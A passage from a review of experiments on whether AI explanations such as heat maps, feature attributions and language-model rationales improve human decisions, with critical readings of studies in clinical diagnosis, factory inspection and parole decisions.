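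Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. For instance, a counterfactual might help someone explore how a system behaves but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. In one of the included studies, by Bauer and colleagues, participants decided whether to invest in borrowers. Those who saw predictions with LIME scores as explanations did worse than those who saw the predictions alone. The scores changed how much weight participants gave to each fact about a borrower, which sometimes led them to rely on wrong predictions.

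It is hard to tell how often results like this reflect a real difference between situations. About half of the variation between results in the AI-only comparison was beyond what chance would produce. When Haag removed the five most extreme results, this share fell to 15%, while the average effect stayed almost the same, at 0.10. That might mean explanations have a small effect in nearly every situation, although removing extreme results will always make the rest look more alike.

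Although the average effect was small, people still had room to improve. Guo and colleagues re-analyzed the experiments on fake hotel reviews and on book and beer reviews, and estimated that better use of the information in the reviews could raise accuracy by roughly 10% to 15% over what people could achieve with the AI's prediction alone. Explanations could in principle help people find that information, but only the explanations for the hotel reviews reliably raised accuracy.

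### Whether people and AI should decide together

If people perform better with AI than alone, that does not show that a person should be involved, because the AI might do better by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

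Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

| People with AI compared with | Explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.25 | −0.21 |

These figures are weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's because they mostly compare results from different experiments. For example, researchers might have added explanations to harder tasks, which could hide a benefit. Still, the two methods reached much the same conclusion.

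Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which shared a design and used an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People classified 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had always followed the AI. They classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI.

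Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to help the people who know least about the task and most need help, because they are also the least able to recognise a bad explanation.

Having a person work with an AI can be a reasonable choice even when the two perform worse than the AI alone. The law may require a person to decide, and a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge needs to know whether she does better with the AI than without it. A doctor may also prevent a few disastrous errors while making more minor ones, and an average accuracy score counts all these errors equally.

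### A conflicting result from generative AI

Most of the experiments in these meta-analyses used older systems that predict a category or a number. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined generative AI, such as chatbots, in a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by searching for papers, deciding which to include and extracting the results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers.

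The pattern was the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (effect size 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effects because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

By contrast, the gain from using AI over working alone was significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result seems to contradict both Haag and the 2024 meta-analysis, but it does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain.

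Two invented experiments show why. In one, law students score 50% alone and 70% with a chatbot that explains its answers, a gain of 20 points. In the other, programmers score 60% alone and 65% with a tool that suggests code without explaining it, a gain of 5 points. But the chatbot may have been better at law than the tool was at programming. If the law students would also have scored 70% with the chatbot's answers alone, its explanations did not raise their scores.

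Haag's comparison avoids this problem because the groups with and without explanations usually did the same task with the same AI. Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, and their baseline was people alone, so they can't distinguish a gain from better advice from a gain from an explanation. They describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, although a p-value of 0.002 would still be significant after correcting for about 25 tests. Differences between the experiments are therefore a more likely cause of the result than chance.

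Part of the conflict could still be real. Haag included only feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations, whereas explanations from generative AI are usually in ordinary language. Written rationales may help more, as they did when Cohen and colleagues gave students law school admissions questions. To find out, researchers would need to pool experiments that randomly assign people to see a generative AI's answers with or without its written explanations.

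Using AI agents adds some uncertainty, but probably not enough to explain the conflict. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The only human checks were done by the researchers themselves, on equally small samples.

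### Short experiments with little chance to learn

Many participants in the experiments behind these averages were crowd workers with little at stake, unlike most people making decisions in professional work. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although its 2024 predecessor found no significant difference between types of participant.

Haag also included only classification tasks and measured only accuracy, so saving time or teaching people something useful for later would not have counted as a benefit. The people who judged beer and book reviews for Bansal and colleagues spent an average of 13 minutes on the whole experiment, while a loan officer who uses one model for years has much longer to learn what its explanations mean.

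Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that this lack of learning has made the results too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers gave any participants such feedback.

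Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse by 0.31 than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people what to look for. Someone who repeatedly sees the AI go wrong after highlighting a reviewer's jokes can learn to distrust such explanations. In three studies that had recorded every decision, Berger and colleagues also found that people learned over time to agree with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals.

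However, the result for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 effects, and no study randomly varied whether people received feedback. The comparison also uses the better of people alone and AI alone as its baseline, so it does not isolate what the explanations added. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants learned the right answer after every question. Those who saw explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but so did those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

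A better test would randomly assign people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, and follow them long enough for them to learn. Even if the combination worked, it would be hard to use in professions where feedback is slow or missing. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

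## Experiments in medicine, parole and inspection

Experiments with professionals have produced very different results. Heat maps helped factory inspectors and radiologists work with an AI that was usually right, but did not protect hospital clinicians from a systematically biased one. Few experiments have tested explanations on clinicians treating real patients.

### Clinicians and a biased AI

US regulators have encouraged developers to explain their medical AI systems so that clinicians can catch faulty reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians do catch it, in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

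The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the likely cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the predictions.

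One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with each model.

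| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this gain could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that interval, more than a third of the loss would remain. The extra 1.5 points with the ordinary model are also uncertain.

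The maps showed that the model was relying on the wrong area, but to benefit from this, a clinician had to realise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was worthless, and ignore it when making her own diagnosis. Even if she did all this perfectly, she would only match her accuracy without AI. She also could not tell from the map whether the prediction was wrong, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia.

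### Factory inspectors and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had much better results with heat maps in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). In their first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. An AI gave each board a quality score. Some workers saw only the score, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that looked different from a faultless board.

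The second experiment used the same design with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of faulty and sound items that people identified correctly. Someone who approved every circuit board would score only 50%.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
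|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. On average, people who saw only its score did worse than the AI alone, while those who also saw heat maps did slightly better than it. Workers took about five seconds per board and radiologists about ten seconds per X-ray, with or without the maps.

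Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to workers following the AI more often when it was right and overruling it more often when it was wrong. The figures support the first reason much better than the second. The heat maps stopped each worker from wrongly overruling the AI on about ten boards. The AI's accuracy scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, so when the share of its mistakes that workers overruled rose from 86.4% to 96.9%, each worker caught about half a mistake more.

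The radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes with heat maps, but this difference is imprecise because the AI was wrong about only five X-rays here too. They found the same share of lesions in both groups. Their whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% of the healthy X-rays to about 23%.

### Why heat maps helped in one study and not the other

Senoner and colleagues suggest that heat maps helped less in Jabbour and colleagues' study because the biased explanations lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. Lower trust might explain the small gain with the ordinary model, but it cannot explain why the heat maps failed to undo the harm of the biased model, since clinicians who trusted the AI less should have followed its bad advice less often.

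A better explanation is that the factory workers could check what the heat map showed them. If it highlighted a corner of a circuit board, a worker could see whether a component was missing there. Fok and Weld expect verifiable explanations like this to help. A clinician diagnosing respiratory failure, however, has to combine the X-ray with the patient's symptoms and test results, so a highlighted spot can't settle the diagnosis.

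The radiologists' task falls between these two. They could examine a highlighted spot and decide whether it was a lesion, which would help them dismiss false alarms. But when the AI missed a lesion, the map probably gave them no reason to examine that spot.

The AI's accuracy also differed between the studies. It was right about 195 of the 200 circuit boards, so anything that made workers agree with it more often would have improved their results. Agreeing more often with the biased model would have done harm. Neither study varied how easily people could check the explanation while keeping the AI's accuracy the same, so they can't show how much each factor mattered.

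Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps and found a similar pattern. When people had to judge an image, as the radiologists did, the maps usually helped only if the AI was right. For tasks that involved judging the AI itself, such as predicting its output, they usually helped only if it was wrong. The method for producing the maps made surprisingly little difference.

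This distinction matters for what regulators hope explanations will achieve. A heat map may help an engineer who is looking for faults in a model but may not help a clinician, who is focused on her patient.

### Counting favourable studies of medical imaging

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* seems more encouraging. It covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies, and trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 that measured it. In 20 of 22 studies, clinicians considered the explanations useful for their work.

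But some of the better decisions were due to the AI's predictions, not the explanations. One of the 23 favourable studies tested 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The 0.8 points added by the map were not statistically significant. When the map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

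Studies that compare people working with AI to people working without it tend to report positive results, whether or not the AI gives explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 87 such studies, and 76 reported positive results. It found that explanations had both good and bad effects, as did telling people how uncertain the AI was.

Most of the imaging studies were also small, with ten or fewer clinicians taking part in 33 of the 51. The review judged only eight studies to have a low risk of bias. It did not include the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues, Senoner and colleagues, or Chanda and colleagues, who tested explanations on 116 clinicians diagnosing skin cancer.

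Some of the better studies had discouraging results. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases using AI advice with increasingly detailed explanations. The more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version of the advice.

The increase in trust is hard to interpret without a test of whether people trusted the AI for good reason. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included cases that it got wrong.

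Two experiments outside the main review suggest why explanations rarely prevent such mistakes. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined mannequins representing intensive-care patients with sepsis and prescribed treatment after an AI gave safe or unsafe advice. According to the imaging review, they looked at the explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe. The review also describes an experiment in which 92 radiologists read mammograms. Heat maps did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation method did not cause the failure.

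According to the review, explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives are more promising. Both studies with positive safety results used this approach. In one, clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis.

But those studies had only 16 and 10 participants. The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations comes from a larger experiment in which counterfactual images produced more trust and satisfaction than LIME and another form of heat map. The 118 participants were not medical experts, so the experiment does not show that such images help doctors make better diagnoses.

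### Clinicians and rationales from language models

Even experienced clinicians can follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

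A fluent rationale from a language model might make this problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. Few randomised experiments have separated the effect of a language model's rationale on clinicians from the effect of its diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

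| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group with no AI. It also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw only a diagnosis, although the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

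Part of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, instead of 15, and that extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit, though with fewer cases they were also less likely to detect one. Another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, did favour the step-by-step reasoning.

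Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong advice less often than those who saw the list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw just a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's mistakes therefore holds only in comparison with the list. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

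The result for the list of five is surprising because doctors are trained to compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This does not fully explain why doctors so often chose the first item when it was wrong.

Other trials have tested access to a language model rather than its explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access to a capable model was clearly not enough, but the trial can't show whether better explanations would have helped.

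### Evidence from real practice

Nearly all this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. Clinicians in these experiments know that their mistakes will not harm a patient, and they cannot order another test when unsure. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Its own experiment tested AI suggestions during spoken consultations, but these were simulated.

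The imaging review found only four studies that tested explanations in a clinical setting with real or nearly real patient encounters. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw an AI's predictions and heat maps while checking X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. A second study reported more accurate diagnoses of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. In a third, 46 clinicians at six hospitals rated about three-quarters of the explanations for fetal ultrasound scans useful.

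These results do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's predictions. The review found no studies that measured whether patients' health improved or whether clinicians got better at using explanations over time. A hospital considering buying an explanation tool therefore has almost no direct evidence of how it would affect patients.

### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

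In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, a chart showing people how much an AI's reliability differed between racial groups and how much each feature contributed to the difference. A feature attribution might show how much a defendant's criminal record affected a prediction, but it does not show whether the model works equally well for Black and white defendants. The misleading explanations in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment hid the use of race altogether.

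The participants were 48 members of the US public, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They read profiles based on real criminal records and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers had altered the profiles so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Each participant made decisions under three conditions: without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation and a fairness chart.

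The researchers compared how accurately each participant judged different groups. A gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white candidates could mean, for example, 70% accuracy for one group and 50% for the other. The last row of the table shows the estimated average gap that would arise by chance if every decision had a 60% probability of being right, whatever the candidate's race or sex.

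| | Alone | AI recommendation | Recommendation and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the fairness charts made decisions fairer, and they report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. But the gaps shrink almost exactly as they would if participants had no bias in any condition and only made more decisions. With eight decisions, a participant judged only four candidates of each race, so one different answer changed her accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. With 32 decisions, one different answer changed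 it by about 6 points.

The study also found that participants' refusals of parole were more accurate with the fairness charts. On average, 45.3% of the candidates they refused when working alone had gone on to reoffend, compared with 62.8% with the charts. The 45.3% figure is odd because half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right 60% of the time overall must have refused more reoffenders than non-reoffenders. Perhaps the calculation gave a score of zero to participants who refused nobody, which is more likely over eight decisions than over 32.

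It is also unclear why the charts would help. The AI's recommendations were right only half the time by design, and the charts came from a random number generator, so neither contained useful information about a candidate. The charts may have worked as a reminder to watch for racial bias, in which case a written warning might work as well. They also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Participants correctly identified which group the AI was biased against only 60% of the time.

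A fairer test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition and include a group that saw only a warning. It would also use a real model with a known bias, so that people who understood the chart could correct for it.
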